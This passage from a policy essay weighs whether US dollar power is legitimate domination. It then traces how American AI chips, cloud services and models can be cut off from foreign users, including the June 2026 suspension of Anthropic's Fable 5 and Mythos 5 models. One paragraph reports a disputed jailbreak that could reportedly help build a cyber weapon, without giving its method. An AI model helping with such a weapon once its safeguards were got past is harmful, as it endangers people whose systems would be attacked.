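Turkey, India, Brazil and the Gulf states mostly put up with dollar power while developing alternatives to it. Turkish banks dropped Russian customers when Washington threatened them. The UAE and Saudi Arabia belong to mBridge but keep their currencies tied to the dollar. India lets trading partners settle in rupees as well as dollars, and its central bank has proposed linking the BRICS countries' digital currencies. Some moves away from the dollar have ordinary commercial motives. African governments, for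 example, support a regional payment system that settles trade in local currencies partly because it could save the continent an estimated 5 billion dollars a year in scarce hard currency.

President Trump has threatened tariffs against countries that try to move away from the dollar. The Supreme Court has since ruled out his quickest way of imposing them, but the threat weakens the case that these countries participate willingly, because a government that Washington is prepared to punish for leaving may stay even if it is discontented.

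The poorest countries are the hardest to classify. Most have no swap line, few reserves to move into gold and no payment system of their own, so they show almost no sign of preparing to leave the dollar system, whether they accept dollar power or only put up with it.

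## Does toleration make domination acceptable?

The fact that states tolerate dollar power does not by itself show that it is acceptable. This applies even to the poorest countries, which keep using dollars without preparing to leave and which a defender of dollar power might count among its supporters.

A defender could argue that states consented to American power, that they benefit from it, that nothing better is feasible, or that the United States uses it for good purposes. These arguments are separate, since a country that never consented may still be better off.

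### Consent when refusal is ruinous

The political scientist David Lake treats hierarchy between states as a contract, as Lanoszka explains in *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* (2011). The weaker state gives up part of its right to make decisions in exchange for security, order and economic stability from the stronger one. Neither would enter the contract unless it expected to gain. On this view, a government that keeps its reserves in dollars, knowing that the United States could freeze them, has made an unwritten contract.

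Lanoszka doubts that anyone can reliably identify consent of this kind. A weak state may agree because it likes the terms or because it has no other option, and the agreement looks the same from outside. Lanoszka borrows three reasons for obeying a rule from another political scientist, Ian Hurd: fear of punishment, self-interest, and a belief that the rule is legitimate. A Turkish bank that turns away a payment from Sberbank could be acting for any of these reasons. Only the last looks much like consent, and most banks probably never ask whether the rule is legitimate.

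Guajardo, drawing on Ronzoni, suggests that an agreement should count when the parties are free and equal, which requires that they have adequate means and bargaining power and that accepting is not their only reasonable option. Many users of the dollar do not meet the last condition. Brainard (2025), in *Exorbitant Pillage*, puts the share of trade priced in dollars at 74 percent in Asia and 96 percent in the Americas, so a Peruvian exporter who refused dollars would have few customers left.

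The condition cannot be quite right, though, because a patient who will die without surgery can still give valid consent to it, even though refusing would be unreasonable. Bryan's *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* complains that republicans have left the phrase "no reasonable alternative" unclear even for workers, the case they discuss most.

But the surgeon did not cause the illness, whereas Washington makes some alternatives to the dollar worse, for instance by threatening a Turkish bank over a payment in euros. The patient also agrees only to one operation, not to letting the surgeon decide afterwards whom she may do business with. A firm that accepts dollars because its suppliers want them has also agreed to very little. An agreement can still be valid when leaving would be ruinous, but it is then much harder to believe that a state authorised an open-ended power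 over itself.

At Bretton Woods in 1944, governments openly agreed to a system centred on the dollar. They promised to fix their currencies to it, and the United States promised to exchange their dollars for gold at 35 dollars an ounce. Guajardo finds no evidence that any group captured that agreement. Other governments could hold Washington to the gold promise until President Nixon ended it in 1971. But many of today's states were still colonies in 1944. For the states that did take part, their agreement to rules about exchange rates is not evidence that they would have let the US Treasury decide who may sell plane tickets in Kazakhstan.

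### Why silence is poor evidence

Quiet compliance is especially hard to interpret, because we would expect no complaints from either a contented government or a frightened one. Pettit argues in *A Republican Law of Peoples* that when a strong state controls a weak one by intimidation, the weak state can keep up a pretence of independence. Because it restrains itself, nobody has to give an order, and its government can tell voters that it chose the policy freely. The stronger government may be happy to go along with this to avoid looking like a bully. For example, a transport minister who bars Iranian aircraft to please Washington can cite air safety as the reason.

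Critics of dollar power who argue that silence does not show consent should also accept that it does not show fear. If they treat complaints as proof of domination and silence as proof that the domination is working, no evidence could count against their theory.

Governments also complain about the dollar's role. Exploring Economics' *How the International Reserve Currency System Works* quotes President Lula of Brazil asking in April 2023, "Who decided it should be the dollar?" Brazil kept using dollars, but it tolerates them only in the sense of putting up with them. That kind of toleration doesn't support a defense of domination based on consent.

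### Benefits to the dominated

A defender can give up on consent and argue that other states are better off anyway. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger concluded from the Great Depression that the world economy needs one state willing and able to keep it stable. Among other things, that state supplies a currency for trade and enough ready money in a crisis. Lanoszka recounts that later theorists called these public goods, meaning that one country's use leaves no less for others and no country can be shut out.

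Some of what the dollar provides fits that definition. For example, OFAC cannot stop an Iranian trader from quoting prices in dollars. Access to dollar payments does not fit, because Washington can exclude people from it and does. Kindleberger's argument therefore supports having a dominant currency much better than it supports the power to exclude.

Economists also disagree about who gets most of the gains. Mayer (2021), in *The “exorbitant privilege” and “exorbitant duty” of the United States*, describes the monetary system as a form of global insurance. In normal times the United States earns more on its foreign assets than it pays on its foreign debts, and the difference works like a premium. In return, it has a duty to bear losses on the value of those assets and debts in bad times. Rodríguez (2025) instead describes the United States and Europe as a duopoly that supplies the currencies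 for 79 percent of reserves and 91 percent of trade invoicing. On this account, they capture most of the profit from issuing money that others need to hold, and hold back growth in developing countries.

Guajardo accepts that every state benefits from taking part in the monetary system, because it could hardly trade otherwise, but denies that this makes the system fair. For Guajardo, fairness also requires reciprocity, meaning that the arrangement does not steadily wear down one side's autonomy while preserving the other's. Philosophers call the underlying puzzle the paradox of exploitation, in which the victim is better off with the bad deal than with none. In Vrousalis's example, a woman stuck in a pit gains by paying an extortionate price for her rescue, but her gain does not excuse the man who charges it.

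A fair division of the gains would not answer the complaint about domination either. In *Domination and Global Political Justice*, Buckinx, Trejo-Mathys and Waligore ask who has the standing to decide. They point out that a benevolent dominator could produce a just distribution, as a benevolent slave master could treat slaves generously.

On Gädeke's account, domination removes people's options, creates an uncertainty that encourages them to please the powerful, and lowers their standing, so that nobody has to take what they say seriously. People can also suffer these harms as members of a group. Citizens may each be able to plan their own lives, while their state drops a plan for free health care because it expects powerful outsiders to object. Cheap credit may compensate for lost options, and a reliable swap line may reduce the uncertainty, but it is harder to see how either could give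 the citizens back a say in the decision.

A defender can reply that people trade standing for other goods all the time, and that the right comparison is with the domination there would be without American power. Pettit himself allows that dominating an oppressive state may sometimes reduce domination among its people. Some history also supports the defender. In *The Credit-Money Hierarchy*, the philosopher Aaron James (2025) regards the dollar order as a grossly insufficient improvement on the nineteenth-century hierarchy that imperial Britain ran from London. Former colonies at least became states that could issue their own money.

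Gädeke objects that this kind of compensation weighs separate acts, whereas domination is a continuing relation. But a defender can compare relations instead, asking whether a small country would be freer under American power, under Chinese power, or caught between the two. If it would be freest under American power, it has a good reason to prefer that. It would still have a complaint against American power, just as an employee who has found the least domineering boss available can still want a union.

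### The benevolent hegemon

Pettit argues in *A Republican Law of Peoples* that a benevolent hegemon would be the least constrained dominator of all, though some defenders would say that a well-meaning hegemon needs no such union to restrain it. A state strong enough to keep all the others in order would have no equal to check it, so the others would depend on its current and future governments meaning well. Its kindness might even make matters worse by giving them less reason to build defences while they still could.

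John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton, argues in Lanoszka's summary that the United States chose to bind itself after the Second World War by creating institutions with rules and giving weaker states a voice in them. It gave up some chances to exploit those states in exchange for their support for an order that would protect its interests for a long time. A hegemon that has really bound itself no longer fits Pettit's description.

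Ikenberry's argument depends on who can undo the commitments that bind the leading state. The United States ended its friendship treaty with Iran after losing a ruling under it, and has disabled the WTO's appeals body by blocking the appointment of judges. Europe's control of the Russian money at Euroclear has restrained Washington more effectively, because Washington cannot repeal Belgian law.

### Is there a feasible alternative?

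James holds that we should presume any social hierarchy of power, privilege or status is unjust unless its defenders show that it is necessary for a larger public purpose and that suitable checks constrain it. An army, for example, may need ranks to avoid defeat, but its officers must still answer to somebody. Showing that every alternative to a hierarchy is worse or impossible can help meet the first requirement, but it doesn't show that the hierarchy is suitably checked.

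The dollar is hard to dislodge. *Exorbitant Privilege?*, a working paper from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, notes that observers said the dollar system was near its end after the 1971 devaluation and again in 2008, and that it spread further each time. In Liu, Lu and Wang's *Hegemony or Harmony?* (2025), a model of competing currencies, the dollar could lose its dominance if US fiscal capacity deteriorated by 34 percent or the US economy shrank by 32 percent, with everything else unchanged. But these findings concern how big a shock the dollar's dominance could survive. They do not show that the world needs it, just as the difficulty of overthrowing an absolute monarchy does not show that the country needs one.

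Reformers usually propose wider use of Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that the IMF creates and governments can exchange for dollars, euros and other major currencies. Rodríguez would issue them in step with the world's growing demand for reserves. James thinks wider use would protect countries from American interest rate decisions. James also considers a global central bank, but concedes that it might be ineffectual or just as dominating. Issuing new SDRs requires 85 percent of the votes at the IMF, and the United States has more than 16 percent, so it can veto the reform. A defender of American power cannot fairly call a reform infeasible if the main obstacle is an American veto.

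SDRs would not help the importer in Istanbul, however, because private firms cannot hold them. The alternative that matters for sanctions is the less ambitious one of keeping the dollar while Congress, or a treaty, puts checks on the power to exclude people from it. For example, foreign firms could have the right to see the evidence against them, and an independent panel could review secondary sanctions. This would not require a world government, and Pettit's ideal for international relations assumes that many separate states will continue to exist.

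The government could freeze the money first and hold the hearing soon afterwards, as courts already do with suspected proceeds of crime. This would meet defenders' objection that hearings would give smugglers time to move their money. Congress may never agree to any of this, but the obstacle would then be American politics rather than the nature of money. Even if the world needs a dominant currency, the issuing government may not need nearly unchecked power to decide who can use it.

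### Good purposes

Non-proliferation is probably the best purpose a defender of sanctions can cite. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 after years of sanctions, and almost everyone would rather see a frozen bank account than a bombed city. Millar and Tilahun (2026) describe this as the traditional case for sanctions, which treats sanctions as a moral middle ground between diplomacy and war, but they think the evidence of devastating harm makes that case questionable. *A Peaceful Silent Deadly Remedy* (1999) similarly argues that sanctions in effect target the most vulnerable and least political parts of a society.

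Philosophers have written little about the ethics of economic sanctions, a subject that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions* calls "curiously neglected". Many of those who do write about it apply just war theory, arguing that severe sanctions can kill as war does. Critics object that some sanctions, such as arms embargoes, involve no killing, according to *Ethics of economic sanctions* (2026), a conference abstract. But even an arms embargo can do serious harm. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the embargo on the former Yugoslavia kept weapons from Bosnian Muslims who needed them against genocidal attacks.

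The comparison with war also assumes that sanctions replace it. They may have done so in 2015, but in 2026 the United States has used sanctions on Iran alongside air strikes and a naval blockade.

Nearly all of this debate is about whether particular sanctions are justified. A defender of dollar power has to justify Washington's standing ability to impose them, and good purposes do little to justify that ability because nothing limits it to those purposes. The power that helped bring Iran into negotiations in 2012 also drove European companies out of Iran in 2018 and led to a Canadian judge in The Hague losing her credit cards. At most, non-proliferation justifies a power to punish proliferation. Limiting the power to that purpose would require someone outside Washington who could block its other uses, and Washington's power has no such check.

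### Philosophers on the dollar order itself

A few philosophers have judged the dollar order directly, though they focus far more on interest rates and credit than on sanctions. They worry that American monetary policy can make other countries' dollar debts harder to repay. For example, a government that borrows 1 billion dollars when a dollar costs 10 pesos owes 10 billion pesos. If the Federal Reserve then raises interest rates to control American inflation, investors move their money into dollars, and the price of a dollar rises to 15 pesos, the government owes 15 billion pesos without having borrowed more. Guajardo cites the Federal Reserve's tightening in 1979, which is widely considered a main cause of the Latin American debt crisis of the 1980s.

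For James, such cases show that the Federal Reserve acts as a central bank for the world while answering only to Americans. Countries lower in the hierarchy are dominated partly because of its decisions and partly because of rules, expectations and practices that spread its influence abroad. James therefore calls the dollar order a cause of structural domination. A state's responsibilities grow with its place in the hierarchy, so until there is a better system, the Federal Reserve "bears the weight of the world on its shoulders". Its swap lines partly meet this responsibility, but James thinks it is too selective about who gets them.

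Guajardo proposes a principle of non-domination for monetary institutions. They should guarantee every participating state "effective sovereignty", meaning the ability to achieve its own policy objectives. Where interdependence makes this impossible, they should distribute effective sovereignty equally. The principle would restrict the United States but not Mozambique, whose monetary policy hardly affects anyone else. Guajardo suggests limits on how far the exchange rates of strong currencies may move. A strong state could exceed the limits if it paid a penalty into a fund for the other states. The major economies agreed on similar limits in 1987 but later abandoned them.

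Lisa Herzog's *Global Reserve Currencies from the Perspective of Structural Global Justice* (2021) examines how the same hierarchy affects distribution and domination. Guajardo cites it when discussing the view that domination arises in crises, when states rely heavily on creditor governments and international organisations. Guajardo replies that domination comes in degrees and increases as a state's options narrow, long before any crisis. The reply is persuasive because a finance minister who fears a crisis will start pleasing potential rescuers well in advance.

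These cases also expose a weakness in Pettit's theory. The philosopher Mark Rigstad argues that Pettit exaggerates how separate peoples are and how far a state can secure its citizens' freedom alone. He also objects that Pettit recognises domination only where identifiable agents impose it, on purpose or through negligence. In 1979 the Federal Reserve was trying to bring down American inflation, and it would be odd to say that it set out to control Bolivia. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* likewise argues that an account limited to dealings between individual agents is misleading. Pettit's recent work partly meets the criticism by recognising structures that help agents to dominate, but he still has little to say about the harm a structure does when nobody is using it to control anyone.

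### From interest rates to exclusion

The charge of domination is easier to make against sanctions than against interest rates, because someone imposes sanctions on a particular target. Rigstad's criticism is much weaker here, since Pettit's theory was built for this kind of power. The structural accounts still help to explain why the same measure hurts one country so much more than another. LPE Project's *The Antinomies of Peaceful Sanctions* criticises writing on sanctions for ignoring how unevenly countries depend on markets.

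The United States also has less of an excuse for its sanctions than for the side effects of its monetary policy. It cannot run a monetary policy without affecting other countries, so Guajardo does not ask it to stop. But it could run the same monetary policy without threatening a Kazakh ticket agent with sanctions. A defender might reply that sanctions are among America's policy objectives, and so part of its effective sovereignty. But a power to frustrate other states' policies is a strange thing to distribute equally, because if every state had it, none would have much sovereignty left.

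Some sanctions are easier to defend in another respect, because their targets have done terrible things. The Federal Reserve never has that justification for the side effects of its decisions, since no country deserves to have its debts grow because of inflation in the United States. The justification for sanctions does not extend to bystanders, such as the Turkish furniture exporter whose bank is afraid to handle Russian money. Guajardo's penalty fund suggests a remedy for them that nobody seems to have tried. Washington could keep imposing secondary sanctions but would have to compensate third parties for their losses.

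A defender could also try to borrow James's argument that money belongs to the public whose trust gives it value. James concludes that a state may withdraw a private bank's privilege of creating money, and that the banker has no standing to call this domination. By the same logic, perhaps the American public may decide who uses its dollars. But James adds that a banker who dislikes the terms is free to take up another line of work. A country has no such option, and most would find it ruinous to give up foreign trade. The dollar's value as a world currency also depends on the trust of the foreigners who accept it, so by James's own reasoning the dollar belongs partly to them.

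### The three readings again

None of the four reasons justifies the power to exclude in its present form, though the dollar system's benefits and the difficulty of replacing the dollar are good reasons not to abolish the system. If James and Guajardo are right that the order is unjust even apart from sanctions, the three readings of the argument from dollar power differ greatly in how convincing they are.

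The charge of inconsistency still holds, because it doesn't depend on dollar power being just. A critic can avoid it by condemning both dollar power and an AI leader's power, and James and Guajardo show that a person can condemn the dollar order for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Their work also weakens the objection that any test strict enough to count dollar power as domination would count everything as domination. Guajardo applies Lovett's test to the early Bretton Woods years, when governments tightly controlled the movement of money across borders, and finds unfairness but no domination.

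The moral justification fails as it stands, because an unjust arrangement cannot show that a similar one would be just. The defender could instead claim that some injustices are worth living with, which is true, and dollar power may well be one of them. But much of the reason to live with dollar power is the harm that would come from dismantling a system everyone already uses. A town may sensibly keep a badly placed dam because removing it would flood the valley, and still have no reason to build a second one. To the extent that an AI leader's power does not exist yet, the defender needs reasons for creating it.

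Whether the domination is unjust hardly affects the forecast, since governments adapt to unjust arrangements as well as to just ones. Injustice would change the forecast only if it made enough governments angry enough to pay for a way to escape.

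## How access to AI chips, cloud services and models can be cut off

Some of an AI leader's power already exists. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, a leading American AI company. Within hours, the company's two most powerful models had stopped working for all customers worldwide.

To see how an American decision can affect a user abroad, suppose a network of six hospitals in Portugal, a NATO ally, relies on an American model to summarise patients' records, draft discharge letters and suggest which scans a radiologist should read first. A Portuguese software firm built the system, which sends each request to an American cloud company's data centre outside Lisbon. The model runs there on chips that Nvidia designed in California and TSMC made in Taiwan.

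### Five points of control

The hospitals can lose the model in at least five ways:

| What ends | Who can end it | Main legal basis | How soon the hospitals notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of new chips | Commerce Department, Nvidia | US export control law | Months or years |
| Chip repairs and software | Commerce Department, Nvidia, server makers | Export control law, service contracts | Months, as parts fail |
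| The cloud contract | The cloud company, OFAC, the EU | Contract terms, sanctions law | Minutes |
| Access to the model | The model's developer, Commerce Department | Terms of use, export control law | Hours |
| Updates and newer models | The model's developer | Usually contract terms alone | Months, or sooner after a security flaw |

Having the data centre in Portugal helps the hospitals only a little. Portuguese police could enter the building, but the cloud company's engineers in the United States could still close the hospitals' account.

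Refusing to sell new chips takes effect slowly because the installed ones keep running. US export controls cover the chips even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan, because the foreign direct product rule extends those controls to foreign goods made with certain American technology or software.

Chips also break. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, it recorded 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days and traced nearly three-fifths of them to the chips. If each of those faults had required a new chip, Meta would have replaced about one chip in ten over a year at that rate. Many faults need only a restart, and answering a hospital's requests strains chips less than training does, so the data centre could probably run for a few years without spare parts.

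A cloud company can close an account whenever its terms allow, and it must stop serving any customer that OFAC lists. To reassure Europeans, Microsoft promised in April 2025 to fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. But it could lose, or have to obey the order during the case.

### Chip licences and export packages

Portugal can buy advanced chips without an American licence, but in January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put it in a middle tier of countries whose chip imports the United States would cap. Neighbouring Spain faced no cap. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. Neither decision had much to do with anything Portugal did.

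The formal repeal came in a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, not the Bank for International Settlements). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day the government published it, with public comments to follow. The rule restores licence requirements for several groups of countries, including China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The bureau also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers would divert chips.

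Qualifying American companies in those five countries are exempt if the supplier reports the sale. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs the US government's permission to buy chips that a qualifying American competitor in the same city can buy without it.

The rule also restricts what data centres do with the chips. Anyone, anywhere, who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies if the data centre serves companies from Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or their foreign subsidiaries.

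"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the number of H100s that reaches the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758

A data centre can therefore rent out about 760 of these chips to Chinese companies before the rule applies, or fewer if the chips are faster. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

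A Portuguese-owned data centre could therefore lose its chip supply for serving customers that Portuguese law allows it to serve. This looks much like a secondary sanction. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Treasury, which runs OFAC, and the National Security Council produced the rule.

Washington also wants other countries to buy American AI. An executive order of July 2025 created a programme for exporting full packages, in which a group of companies supplies chips, servers, cloud services, models and applications together. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications to the programme by July 2026, three times as many as it expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In November it selected the first 33 packages and said companies could apply from 30 November for help with particular deals abroad,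 according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026) notes that the government's help is conditional.

*It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) criticises the programme and argues that the administration should use it as economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. For the hospitals, the main drawback is that a package puts all five points of control in American hands. If they bought the parts separately, they could replace one more easily.

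### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that week. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but with extra safeguards. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to only a limited group because of fears about what it could do in a cyberattack.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

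The dispute was over a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) that someone, reportedly Amazon, had shown to the government. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other companies' public models could also find.

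If the Portuguese hospitals had been using Fable 5, they would have lost it late on a Friday evening. Anthropic's other models still worked, so the software firm could have switched to one of them fairly quickly. But a hospital should not change a medical tool without testing the new version. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's note, warns companies to check their validation procedures and the rules of their sector before rerouting work to another model. Doctors would probably have written their own discharge letters for a few weeks, which would have been more a nuisance than a danger unless hospitals had cut staff because the model did the work.

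The department restored access in stages. On 26 June it allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of about 100 approved organisations, all American, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that losing access had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

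Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

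The department had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires. Officials had regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

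The order's legality is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, whereas the order covered every foreigner. A more basic problem is that a doctor in Lisbon who asks the model a question receives only an answer, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, stay on the company's servers. The department had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

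The department's best reply is that access could give away part of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, and the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States expressly exclude that version.

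Sanctions law might not have served the government any better, because IEEPA's exemption for books, films and other information may cover a model's answers. The company Legion Legaltech made this argument in a lawsuit on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide the question. The chip rule of November 2026 also left it open. That rule removed the entry for model weights that the Biden administration had added to the export control list, so private letters are now the most likely tool for another cut-off.

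At the government's request, and without needing a letter, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners at first and delayed the public launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the process was not ideal.

Commercial interests are one restraint on Washington. Rozenshtein thinks the government wanted to settle with Anthropic quickly because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. Foreign customers have this influence only as a group, so the Portuguese hospitals could not have used it to get their own access back.

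### Decisions by the companies

A company can also cut off a customer without an order from its own government, sometimes because it is cautious about the law and sometimes because it disapproves of what the customer is doing.

Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost access to his Microsoft email after President Trump sanctioned him in February 2025. He moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service, according to an Associated Press report that JusticeInfo recounts. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ever stopped serving the court. But Techzine reports that Microsoft was in contact with the court while Khan's account was being disconnected, and heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* describes a continuing dispute about who disconnected it. Microsoft's denial could be true even if Khan lost his email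 because of the sanctions, since the court itself may have removed him to protect everyone else's accounts, much as banks drop risky customers without being ordered to.

In July 2025, Microsoft cut off its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because the EU had sanctioned Nayara's refinery on 18 July. Nayara had about 8 percent of India's refining capacity and 7 percent of its petrol stations, according to S&P Global. European sanctions did not bind an Indian company in India, and Nayara complained that Microsoft had acted solely on its own "unilateral interpretation" of them.

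Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for an injunction. Rediff (2025) reports that Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, before the court heard the case. The judges so never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to stop them. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* quotes Microsoft as saying it was committed to its Indian customers and was in talks with the EU.

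Microsoft restored service within days of a local lawsuit, which is encouraging for users abroad. However, Nayara was an important company in a market that Microsoft had strong reasons to keep. It also helped Nayara that the sanctions were European. If OFAC had listed the company, an Indian court could still have ordered Microsoft to keep serving it, but Microsoft would then have had to disobey either the court or its own government.

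Two months later Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry on ethical grounds, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit had stored huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and that, like every company, it decides what to offer its customers. Many people who welcomed that decision would be less happy if a company they disagreed with used the same freedom.

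Anthropic's own exclusions are broader. In September 2025 it stopped serving any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or other countries where Anthropic does not sell. Before then, a Chinese company could get access through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such owners to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

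No law required Anthropic's rule, but it works much like OFAC's 50 percent rule, and it could cut off a hospital because of who owns it. At the time, an insurer controlled by the Chinese conglomerate Fosun owned most of Luz Saúde, one of Portugal's largest private hospital groups. If the six hospitals had a similar parent company, they could lose access to the model, whatever they used it for.

### Models and discoveries held back

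A company can also deny access to a model by never releasing it. Hospitals that could have used the model then have no contract to enforce and lose no existing service, and they may not know it exists.

The leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Neither company has said how far ahead of its public models these are, and outsiders can't measure the gap.

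Companies have good reasons to hold some models back. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. Giving it to trusted defenders first lets them repair their systems, but someone has to choose those defenders. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that after the controls ended in June, Anthropic and the administration continued with a programme that the company had said would give Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. A hospital network left out of the programme must defend its records without a tool that some American organisations have. The US government often sees a new model before anyone abroad does. Under a voluntary scheme from June 2026, developers can offer it their most powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

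The cryptography findings show how this can affect even a close ally. Anthropic and OpenAI each promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) publicly called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer encryption standards that the findings do not affect.

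Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he would not say who had made it and said such questions were "for NSA". Britain's intelligence relationship with the United States is among the closest of any country. No public record shows what Washington told Portugal, or when.

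Most security researchers would probably defend the secrecy. Publishing the methods could have helped criminals before anyone had time to replace the affected systems. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat. Whitehouse agreed and pointed out that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70 percent of British internet traffic.

But the arrangement let one government know about a weakness in everyone's systems before the others did. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and said it would remain "the domain of national security". This suggests that some intelligence agencies might be able to exploit it. If so, the advantage would resemble the panopticon effect, but it would not require control of any hub. None of the evidence shows that the United States has used the findings in this way.

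Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said the companies should act in the interest of "the American people and the world" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). He also called their cooperation with the government essential to America's commercial leadership and national security. American and global interests overlapped in this case, since nobody benefits from broken encryption. They would overlap less if a withheld model produced a discovery that gave its holder an economic or military advantage.

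### What the hospitals could use instead

The hospitals could do without an American cloud or model by running an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The strongest ones come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023.

A lag of that size matters little for discharge letters, but it could matter a great deal to a defence ministry whose attackers have the newest model.

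The hardware needed to run a model is affordable. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights at one byte each, so it needs about 671 gigabytes of memory. A single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes and costs a few hundred thousand dollars. Newer models are often larger, but a network of six hospitals could still run one on a few servers. Testing the model on medical work and hiring people to maintain it would probably cost more than the servers.

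Once the hospitals had a copy of the model's weights, neither Washington nor Beijing could take it back, and patients' records would never leave the building. The hospitals would still depend on the Chinese developer for improved versions, which it could stop publishing. Alibaba, for example, did not publish the weights of Qwen3-Max, its most powerful model of 2025. A hospital that did not want to rely on China could use open-weight models from European and American companies.

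The chips would most likely still be American. Huawei makes a Chinese alternative, but in May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US export controls, arguing that Huawei had obtained them in breach of those controls. The United States was restricting its own chips and also making the alternative riskier to use, as secondary sanctions do with payments in euros.

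European and Gulf governments are also paying for computing capacity of their own, or at least on their own soil:

- **Europe:** JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany that opened in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The European Commission has proposed up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each.
- **The UAE:** a one-gigawatt data centre is under construction in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts planned for 2026. Its partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia.
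- **Saudi Arabia:** the state-backed company Humain received American permission in November 2025 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. G42, the Emirati company behind the Abu Dhabi project, received permission for as many.

These projects are small beside those of the leading American companies. In October 2025 Anthropic alone agreed to use up to a million of Google's chips. Epoch AI estimated that year that, among the AI supercomputers Epoch could count, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power and China about 15 percent.

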